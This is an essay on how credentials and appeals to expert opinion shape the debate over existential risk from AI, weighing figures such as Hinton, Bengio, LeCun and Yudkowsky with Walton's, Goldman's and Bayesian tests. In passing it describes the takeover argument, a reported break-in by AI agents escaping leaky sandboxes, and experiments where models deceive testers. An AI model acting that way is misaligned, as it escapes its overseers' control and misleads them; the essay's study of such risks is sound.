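# Computer science expertise and the debate over AI existential risk

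## How credentials entered the debate over AI extinction

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. This includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, uses the same scope in its wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which collects reasons to think AI might end the human species or "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future".

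The usual argument for the risk has several steps, each of which has critics. It begins with developers trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work and pursue goals on their own. Developers train these systems by adjusting a very large network of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than writing the behaviour line by line, and nobody fully understands the result. A system could therefore end up pursuing aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Competition between companies, and between countries, gives each developer a reason to release a system before anyone has settled whether its aims are the right ones. As systems grow more capable, people hand them more decisions, or the systems gain power that nobody gave them, and at some point humans can no longer take back control.

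The argument that AI could cause human extinction has many steps and is hard for an outsider to check, so many people look instead at who believes it. An appeal to expertise is an argument that a claim is likely true because a qualified person or group believes it. People on both sides of this debate make such appeals, which can be positive (a pioneer of the field is worried), negative (the person giving the warning has no degree in the subject) or a headcount (most researchers think so).

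### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

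The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no argument. It gives no mechanism by which AI might kill everyone, no probability and no date, so any force it has comes from its signatories. The organisers were open about this. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that one purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and mentioned in its opening sentence that Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The headline also put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is stronger than what people signed, because someone can want both dangers treated as priorities without thinking them equally likely.

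Journalists still cite credentials to support warnings about AI in much the same way. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from November 2026, opens by describing Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. Two months earlier, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that leading figures backed the researcher's warning. Of these figures, Chivers quotes only Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

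Christiano and Bengio are experts in different fields. Christiano is an AI safety researcher, who studies how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human direction. Bengio made his name in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which a system's behaviour comes from training on data. Computer science is far broader than either field and includes cryptography, databases, programming languages and the theory of what machines can compute. Public debate often treats all of this as one profession, though a person can reach the top of one part and know little about the others. A cryptographer may never have trained a neural network, and many people who train them for a living have never worked on misalignment.

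The signature page of the 2023 statement shows how awkward it is to sort signatories by expertise. The Center for AI Safety labelled each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatically checking that hardware and software meet their specifications, is among the other notable figures, along with a congressman and a climate scientist. That seems right if the question is who knows AI. But it also means that the organisers did not consider a Turing Award enough to make someone an AI scientist, even though their press release cited two Turing Awards as evidence of its AI scientists' expertise. The "AI Scientists" group itself includes university researchers in machine learning, company founders, and the director of the Center for AI Safety.

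The signatures did not persuade everyone of similar standing. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and has taught machine learning to a huge online audience, responded a week later in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to newsletter readers. He could not see how AI posed "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He recognised risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought the benefits much larger. The letter compares the alarm to old panics about novels and elevators, and to the warnings that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave when deep learning was new, but notes that this time the fear had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Because Ng respected Hinton and Bengio in particular, he ended the letter by promising to seek out people who could explain the danger. He sensibly treated the signatures as a reason to look for the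 argument, not as a substitute for it.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a reply published the same day as the statement, disputes the word "priority" rather than the signatories' knowledge of AI. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be shutting down their data centres. If they believed that runaway AI would first need a major scientific advance, as the reply supposes most of them did, then harms already under way had a stronger claim to attention. This choice is too stark, since a danger ten years off can need work now. But the reply does show that the statement ranks AI against pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison that a career in machine learning does not teach anyone to make.

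### Counting researchers

Ng's letter also includes an early claim about what most AI researchers believe. Ng relays a point from Chris Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" busy building useful software, which believes the risks can be managed and does not share the views of a loud "AI Safety crowd". Four AI academics and industry researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, make a similar claim in a magazine essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They ask whether anyone really wants governments to control AI research the way they control nuclear weapons research. They suspect that most AI researchers would say no, and conclude that most must, at some level, regard extinction as a remote prospect.

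Neither claim about what most researchers believe is based on a count. Manning gives an impression, and Richards and colleagues infer researchers' beliefs from the fact that they still go to work. But people stay in jobs they think are dangerous for many reasons, including the belief that someone less careful would replace them. Most of the essay by Richards and colleagues makes other arguments, such as that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and the strength of those arguments doesn't depend on how many researchers agree with them.

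People worried about extinction also appeal to collective expert opinion, usually by citing survey medians. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts the typical estimate from several expert groups at between 0.4% and 5%. These estimates and Manning's quiet majority could describe the same people, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can honestly call it unlikely, think the risk manageable and spend the week on useful software. Counting researchers cannot settle whether 5% is reassuring. The result also depends on who is counted. Manning sets safety researchers apart from the AI community, whereas AI Impacts includes experts on AI risk, forecasters and some social scientists among the people best placed to judge.

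### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

The negative appeal has mainly targeted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree. He has written about superhuman AI for more than two decades and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks it poses. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". In 2025, he and the institute's Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth.

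Several reviewers criticized Yudkowsky as much as his argument. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) says that a burnout at eleven ended Yudkowsky's time in mainstream education, dwells on his Harry Potter fan fiction, and declares that he is not "a serious person". Yet near the end, Watkins admits to having no idea whether AI will one day kill us all. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* is harsher still. It calls Yudkowsky an "Internet philosopher" and puts "researchers" in quotation marks when describing his early team, although its main complaint is about his hopes for a posthuman future. Its reviewer nevertheless agrees with him that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone.

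Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, makes a narrower and better complaint about expertise. Yudkowsky and Soares want the nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on any country that pursues research they want banned. Ball points out that they often admit to stepping outside their expertise, then make "huge, confident recommendations" anyway. A doctorate in computer science would not have helped them there, because the subject is nuclear deterrence. Ball also argues that their book never shows why safeguards would be bound to fail. Anyone can raise that objection, and it would be just as strong if a Turing Award winner had written the book.

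A degree is only a proxy for things a reader might reasonably want to know, such as whether Yudkowsky understands how modern neural networks work, or whether specialists have tested his ideas in peer review. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for either. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post from someone who takes AI risk very seriously, examines his old predictions rather than his education. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his small team would probably build an AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. The post acknowledges that it deliberately selected bad predictions and that citing the earliest may be unfair because he was so young. Even so, these predictions are more relevant evidence than a missing degree, because the disputed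 claim is a forecast. They are a reason not to take Yudkowsky's confidence on trust, though the post says his arguments remain worth reading.

The book's publicity addressed the problem by quoting praise on its website from two computer science professors, Bart Selman of Cornell and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin. Selman calls the book a starting point for discussion and Aaronson wants everyone to read and debate it, but neither says there that its thesis is true.

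### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Researchers with the highest credentials disagree about extinction risk. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, but LeCun did not, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted at the time. Three years of rapid progress have not resolved their disagreement. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Bengio said in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

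In October 2026, LeCun said he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini asked him about several incidents of AI agents misbehaving, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun answered that the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. He considers such incidents "totally preventable". But Forlini mentions that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same diagnosis that week and had given it as a main reason why AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree about the engineering but disagree about whether companies that built leaky sandboxes will build sound ones in time, which is partly a judgement about the companies.

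LeCun gave more of his reasons at a forum in Seoul on 12 October, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report on the Korean site iNews24. He said an AI takeover is science fiction because present systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He added that developers can tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many areas, so he thinks no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and take over. His remark about present systems does little to answer the usual argument for extinction risk, which concerns more capable ones. His claim about gradual progress matters more because, if correct, it undercuts stories of a sudden takeover, though people could still give up control a little at a time.

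The split extends beyond the three famous men. Three of the four people who wrote the essay against extinction fears belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that appears beside Bengio's name on the 2023 statement. An outsider who tries to defer to the best-qualified people can easily find no agreed view to defer to. In *AI Ethics*, for example, the reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, hesitate to judge Yudkowsky and Soares's book at all because large numbers of "exceedingly qualified experts" disagree.

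### Expert opinion as one argument among ten

AI Impacts lists ten arguments, each with a few objections, that help show what kind of reason an appeal to expertise is. Most describe a way for things to go wrong. For example, capable AI agents might have the wrong goals, events might move too fast for people to steer, or AI might help somebody develop another catastrophic technology. The list also includes multi-agent dynamics and expert opinion, which are quite different kinds of argument.

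According to the argument from multi-agent dynamics, competition can produce results none of the competitors wants, and AI will make such competition more intense. Sometimes these results occur because behaviour that survives well spreads, whether or not anyone likes it. In other cases, the stakes are so high that even well-meaning parties do best by taking risks that endanger everybody, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. AI Impacts objects that nobody knows which way AI will push the many competitive situations in the world. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, note that better information about who is ahead might ease a race, since rivals race hardest when the winner is uncertain. A reader can test all of these claims by thinking about competition and looking for cases, regardless of who put the argument forward.

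The argument from expert opinion depends on credentials. It says that certain groups are best placed to judge the risk, and that their typical members give extinction or a similar loss of power a probability worth worrying about. Testing this argument requires examining the experts themselves. AI Impacts objects that most of these groups have shown no skill at forecasting, and that none has shown any at predicting speculative events more than five years away. Another AI Impacts page classes expert opinion as "general evidence", which doesn't point to any particular scenario. AI Impacts also warns that its ten arguments often overlap. Experts presumably worry because of considerations like the other nine, so someone who has already weighed those risks counting them twice by treating the experts' worry as new evidence.

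AI Impacts invited its readers to vote on how compelling they found each argument in a list of ten. In one discussion of the list, a reader was surprised that expert opinion was rated the least compelling. Others replied that AI experts had a poor record on the subject, and that their opinion was mainly useful to people who had not looked into the arguments themselves.

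## When an expert's word is good evidence

Some readers who discussed AI Impacts' list thought expert opinion was mainly useful to people who had not looked into the arguments. Philosophers have worked on versions of that idea for decades. Everyone has to rely on experts for some things, although older logic textbooks classed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Patients take a cardiologist's word about a heart valve, and the cardiologist takes an engineer's word about the scanner. People therefore need some way to tell a reasonable appeal to authority from a bad one.

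### Walton's six questions

The best-known test comes from Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, he treats the appeal as a distinctive form of argument with its own critical questions. It has three premises: a person is an expert in some domain, that person asserts a claim, and the claim falls within the domain. A listener who grants all three may accept the claim for the time being. The reasoning is defeasible, which means new information can overturn the conclusion even if every premise stays true. If a sceptic asks a critical question and gets no answer, the argument no longer supports the claim until someone provides one.

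*Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) names six questions to ask about an expert's word: expertise, field, opinion, trustworthiness, consistency and backup evidence. Suppose a newspaper reports that a leading computer scientist says AI may kill everyone. The expertise question is how credible the scientist is as an expert source. The description "leading computer scientist" is too broad to answer it, because it fits a pioneer of database design and a pioneer of deep learning equally well.

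One test of an expert's word is whether the claim falls within the expert's field. This test is hard to apply to the claim that AI poses an existential risk, because that claim belongs to no single field. It is partly about how trained networks behave and partly about what companies, armies and governments will do with them. A computer scientist may know no more about the second part than a careful newspaper reader does.

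The opinion question is about what the person asserted. "May" can describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in two, and reporters shorten what scientists say. A scientist who signed the 2023 extinction statement endorsed a view about priorities and gave no probability. A listener should want the scientist's own words, preferably with a numerical probability.

Trustworthiness covers honesty, care and bias. A company founder who warns of extinction may be sincere or may be advertising the product's power, and a founder who dismisses the danger also has an obvious interest. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) returned to the role of trust in such arguments and built the questions into three formal models of reasoning.

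Consistency means agreement with other experts. The newspaper's scientist disagrees with Yann LeCun or, if the scientist is LeCun, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes LeCun as a friend and frequent debating opponent who sees several of the questions quite differently. Consistency doesn't require unanimity, since a lone dissenter would matter much less than an even split. But quoting one famous person is never enough when others of equal standing disagree.

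The last question is whether the assertion rests on any backup evidence. Nobody has observed an AI causing an extinction, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as experiments in which models deceive their testers, or reasoning about how competition affects companies. To answer the question, the scientist must present the argument, and the listener can then examine it as well as the scientist.

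An unanswered critical question leaves an expert's claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. Walton (2007) writes of expert opinion being "rebutted or undercut" by such questions. A rebuttal gives a reason to think the claim is false, whereas an undercutting objection only removes the support that the expert's word gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's lack of a degree can at most undercut his claim that AI is dangerous. It doesn't show that AI is safe, because the danger could be real even if his opinion were no evidence of it.

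Some philosophers think Walton's test is too generous to experts. Moti Mizrahi has claimed that arguments from expert opinion are weak in general, because studies of many professions find expert judgement only slightly better than chance. In a later exchange, Mizrahi (2019) distinguishes expert opinion from the word of someone who is in a position to know. An office cleaner who saw the server room flood is in a position to know that it flooded, even without expertise in servers. The distinction matters for AI companies because their staff sometimes know things that better-qualified outsiders don't.

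The charge of weakness seems too sweeping, since some experts are very good. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* proposes rebuilding Walton's questions around findings on what makes experts reliable. One well-known finding, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), is that skilled intuition needs a regular environment and long practice with good feedback. A machine learning engineer gets that kind of feedback on whether a training run will work, sometimes within hours, but nobody gets it on predictions about human extinction.

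### Choosing between two experts

Walton warned that expert opinion can overwhelm a person's own deliberation even when the experts are divided. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to decide who is right. He identified five kinds of evidence that can still help the novice.

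The novice can listen to the arguments, including each expert's replies to the other. Many of the statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check them. But the novice can often notice when one expert keeps answering objections while the other repeats the same point. This evidence can mislead, because quick talkers do well in debates whether or not they are right.

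Goldman's next kind of evidence is how many other experts agree with each side. Additional experts' agreement is evidence only if they would have noticed a mistake. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers' agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

A novice can also consider appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, such as degrees, prizes and peer review. These are of limited help in the AI debate. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for related work, so a novice can't use it to decide which of them to believe about extinction.

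The novice can also look at the experts' interests and biases. If one expert's salary depends on the answer and the other's does not, the novice has a reason to trust the second more. In practice, each side of the AI debate can usually point to a motive that might bias the other, and people in a profession find it hard to notice a motive that nearly all of them share.

Finally, a novice can look at an expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the best source of evidence. A statement that only experts can assess at first may later become checkable by anyone. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse in advance, but they can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. AI researchers' predictions about what systems will be able to do by a given year can be checked in the same way, and the dates for some have passed. A prediction of extinction is different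 because nobody would be left to check it if it came true, and until then a critic can call it wrong while its defender calls it early.

### Expertise without a degree, and degrees without expertise

Goldman's novice assumes that both speakers are experts, but in a field as young as AI safety, people also disagree about who is an expert. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, offered a way to decide who counts as one in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can discuss that work as fluently as practitioners but can't do it. People acquire interactional expertise through years of conversation with practitioners, and Collins and Evans doubted that anyone could get it from reading alone.

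Collins became a test case after spending years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. Collins and one of the physicists answered the same written questions about the field, and nine specialists compared their answers. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Collins had never built a detector and could not have done the mathematics.

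On this account, the dispute about Yudkowsky's education becomes the testable question of whether he can discuss the training of large models with the people who train them without their noticing gaps in his knowledge. A degree wouldn't show whether he can. The test is just as demanding for well-qualified people. An engineer with great contributory expertise in training networks may have no expertise of either kind in nuclear deterrence, economics or the history of arms control, and much of the argument about extinction depends on such subjects.

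In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses that term for experts passing judgement in another field without the evidence or skills it requires. A standard example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer with a confidence that the medical evidence never justified. Ballantyne recommends that trespassers be much less confident than they tend to be, particularly because people who lack a skill often have trouble noticing that they lack it. He does not say that experts should always keep to their own fields.

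One of several objections to applying this idea to AI risk is that everyone in the debate is trespassing. Ballantyne recognises that many important questions are hybrids, which need evidence and skills from more than one field, and whether AI will cause human extinction is clearly one of them. A machine learning researcher who predicts how governments will behave is trespassing, and so is a political scientist who predicts what the next generation of models will do. The charge of trespassing is therefore no reason to believe one side over the other, though it is a reason for everyone to be less sure.

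Another objection is that skills sometimes carry over from one field to another. A statistician can find a mistake in a medical trial without medical training. Ballantyne answers that trespassers need some positive reason, beyond feeling clever, to think their skills carry over. That seems right, and the statistician can meet this demand by pointing to the mistake.

A third objection is about who decides the boundaries of a field. If AI safety has no settled methods, it may not have experts the way cardiology does, and outsiders would then have nobody to defer to. Established researchers can also use the charge of trespassing to keep critics out. Twenty years ago, most AI researchers thought worries about superhuman AI were outside their field, and a rule against trespassing would have silenced the people who were thinking about that possibility.

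In *Expert Trespassing Testimony and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), Mikkel Gerken suggests that experts who speak outside their field should say they are not experts in the subject if their audience is likely to assume they are. This takes very little effort and lets the audience give the testimony less weight.

### When the argument replaces the expert

Yudkowsky wrote about authority long before reviewers brought up his missing degree. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), a short essay on a rationality blog, begins with a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving a reason. A sensible listener believes the geologist and doubts the boy. Yudkowsky then describes two other speakers, one who supports a surprising claim with a detailed and careful argument and one whose argument has obvious holes. A sensible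 listener believes the first speaker, this time because of the argument.

The essay explains the difference with a causal chain. If a claim is true, good arguments for it are more likely to exist, and if good arguments exist, experts are more likely to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore evidence about the quality of the arguments, and through them about the truth. Once a listener knows exactly how good the arguments are, the expert's belief adds no further evidence, just as someone who has looked at a thermometer doesn't need to ask what somebody else thought it read. Statisticians say that the argument screens off the authority, or in symbols, P(claim | argument, expert agrees) = P(claim | argument).

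Readers who have fully assessed the case for AI risk can ignore who believes it, but often nobody outside the field can make that assessment. A reader may work through a technical argument about what training does to a network's goals and find it persuasive, yet be unable to tell whether a specialist would find it silly. The specialist's opinion is still informative to that reader, who has read the argument but doesn't know how good it is.

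Experts also know things they can't write down. In the 1970s, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had built a working one from published descriptions alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Researchers who have trained hundreds of models may likewise have a sense of which proposed safeguards will hold up, and be right more often than their stated reasons would suggest. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay that judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only from decades of experience, and that a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

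Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, went much further towards deference in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). Lewis distinguishes the opinion people form by thinking a question through themselves from the one they hold after allowing for the fact that others have thought it through too. On almost any subject, Lewis argues, the second opinion should be close to the view of the relevant experts, and a person's own impression should count as one opinion among many. Someone who studies the case for AI risk and arrives at 60%, while a large group of better-informed people arrive at around 5%, should mostly suspect an error in the 60%, even if it feels like insight, because people who are wrong have that feeling too.

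Yudkowsky rejected this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), arguing mainly that professions can go wrong in predictable ways when nobody in them gains by being right. Modesty also depends on other people not practising it, because if everybody adopted the average view, the average would stop containing any information. Lewis's distinction partly answers this objection, since people can keep forming and publishing their own impressions while acting on the combined view.

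A more practical problem is that modesty requires a consensus to defer to and some agreement about whose opinions count towards it. Lewis's advice works well for the age of the Earth. On extinction from AI, a person who wants to be modest must first decide whether to average the opinions of machine learning researchers, safety researchers, forecasters or all of them, and that decision requires the judgement that modesty was supposed to replace.

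Still, Lewis points out that people are poor at telling when they have fully assessed an argument, which a confident reader of *Argument Screens Off Authority* can easily miss. If a person finds an argument decisive and several capable people who know it well do not, their disagreement is evidence that the person has missed something. Ignoring that evidence would be reckless, but it would also be odd to give up a specific objection that nobody has been able to answer.

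### What ten endorsements are worth

How much a group of experts should change anyone's mind depends heavily on whether its members formed their opinions independently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a reader assigns a 10% probability to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and that any given expert is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false.

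A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the reader multiplies those odds by how many times likelier the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here that factor is 2, so one endorsement changes the odds to 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%.

| What the reader learns | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
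| One expert endorses the claim | 2 to 9 | about 18% |
| Ten independent experts endorse it | 1,024 to 9 | about 99% |
| Ten endorse it, all relying on one shared argument | 2 to 9 | about 18% |
| Ten endorse it, with as much separate evidence as three | 8 to 9 | about 47% |

If each expert's endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true, ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 1,024. Endorsements are independent if learning that one expert endorsed the claim doesn't change the chance that another did, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. If all ten experts rely on one argument and would accept whatever convinced the first of them, then the other nine, like the disciples of Goldman's guru, add no further evidence, and the odds only double.

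AI researchers form their opinions only partly independently. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and in many cases learned from the same few people. If each has checked a shared argument for errors, their agreement adds some evidence, because an argument that has survived ten careful readings is better than one that has survived a single reading. But ten readers won't catch a false premise that they all took from the same source. Agreement among sceptics should be discounted equally, since they also share teachers, employers and arguments.

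Experts who decline to endorse the claim also count as evidence. If each expert has a 60% chance of endorsing the claim when it is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the ratio is still two to one. If five independent experts then endorse it and five decline, the probability that it is true is about 18%, the same as after a single endorsement when no other expert's view is known.

This is why a list of signatures is hard to interpret. In a field of 1,000 such experts, about 600 would sign if the claim were true and about 300 if it were false. An organiser who wanted ten names could easily find them in either case, so the ten names are almost no evidence of whether the claim is true. The share of the whole field that would sign is informative, but a list of signatories does not include it.

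### Two letters from mathematicians

In September 2026, two groups of mathematicians with the highest credentials in their field issued public warnings about AI five days apart. Neither group consisted of AI researchers, and the two warnings were about different things. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, described the following days as perhaps the most consequential week in the history of mathematics.

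The declaration that closed that week had 25 initial signatories, all winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value problems for the understanding that comes from working on them. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and they worry about the training of students. The declaration does not mention extinction, and the medallists use "misalignment" to mean a gap between the companies' goals and those of mathematicians, not the misaligned AI systems in the argument for extinction risk.

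Most of this does very well on Walton's field question, because nobody is better placed than these 25 people to say how mathematical ideas develop and what a rushed announcement leaves out. But experts of similar standing disagreed with them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist at Cambridge, accepts that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is the goal and problem-solving only a means to it. He thinks mathematicians range between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who understand in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

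Two more objections appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the complaints "will not age well", since mathematicians have always revised their idea of what counts as understanding and already build on theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it naive to be surprised that companies have commercial aims, and points out that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they produced. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by then, but the number of signatures doesn't refute either objection. Nguyen's employer is a reason to examine Nguyen's argument more carefully, though any mathematician can check the part about theorems.

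Much of this disagreement is about what mathematics is for. The medallists know a great deal about how their profession works, but they have less authority over what other people should value in it. They have even less when they suggest that mathematicians' troubles "indicate issues that all of humanity might face", which may well be true but is not something their mathematical expertise helps them show.

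The second warning was a letter from 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, to its president, Paul Nurse. The accompanying public notice, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), is dated 16 September. The signatories wanted the society to declare an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), which counted almost 200 of them by the next day. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, posted on Terence Tao's blog, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) responds to many people's suspicion that talk of existential risk is hype from AI companies. He writes that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is alarming.

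Green has a strong case about how fast AI is improving at mathematics. In a letter quoted in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026), the fellows reported that in three months the leading models had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving open research questions. Mathematicians are the right people to ask about this because they know how hard the problems were and can read the proofs themselves, without taking a company's word for it. Their testimony about speed is therefore close to the kind of independent evidence that changes the odds substantially.

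Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the news report, describes how the argument moves from speed to danger. According to this argument, rapid progress in mathematics is a reason to take seriously the risks in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation, because AI will also improve quickly in those areas. This could easily be right. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can often check an answer, which makes it easier to train a system to find one. Whether the progress carries over to biology is a question for AI researchers and biologists.

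The fellows were also writing after AI executives had warned of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, as Luckhurst notes. To the extent that the signatories based their claim of extinction risk on those warnings, their letter repeats existing testimony. A reader who has already counted the executives' warnings as evidence should not count them again just because 42 mathematicians found them credible. The same applies to the 500 or so mathematicians who endorsed the letter later.

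The signatories took some care over trustworthiness, stating near the start of the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." They enforced this rule strictly enough that Tao, who supported the letter, could not sign because of past collaborations with the industry. The drawback was that the rule excluded people who had worked closely with AI companies and were more likely to have picked up some interactional expertise in AI. It also addressed only one kind of interest, since mathematicians whose life's work a machine may soon do faster have their own reasons to want AI to slow down. Gowers is more forthcoming about his interests than most people in this debate. In his post on the medallists' declaration, he discloses that he has free access to OpenAI's models and contacts among its mathematicians, states that OpenAI has never paid him,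 and adds that AI's success has removed one of the main motivations for his own research group.

The Royal Society responded with a conference on 29 October, which Green helped to convene. About 300 people attended in person and 700 online. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes the society's report on the conference, which presents AI as opening new possibilities for mathematics and raising questions about how research "is carried out, understood and shared". Mathematicians have authority on those questions, but the questions are closer to the medallists' subject than to the emergency that the fellows had asked the society to declare.

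### Gowers and the layers of an argument

Gowers wrote about extinction separately, in a different spirit from either letter. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, had set up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he agreed "not because I am an expert" but because he did not know how worried he should be. He clearly gives the kind of disclaimer Gerken asks for, telling readers who know more than he does that the essay is not for them and saying he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk.

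The essay's most useful idea is that a large dispute has layers. The first layer is the objections people think of when they first hear a claim, the second is the common replies to those objections, the third is the replies to those replies, and so on. Gowers compares people who stop at the first layer to climate change deniers who repeat a point that anyone could find answered in a few seconds of searching. He admits that his own doubts about AI risk were first-layer objections until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. Gowers suspects this was mainly because he had little to offer beyond first-layer objections, which did not interest Yudkowsky.

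That is unusually candid evidence about whether skill carries over from one field to another. Gowers agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians have the right sort of training to contribute to AI safety, and they may be right. But one of the most accomplished mathematicians alive spent three hours on the subject without getting far, and he says what changed afterwards was that he started reading about it.

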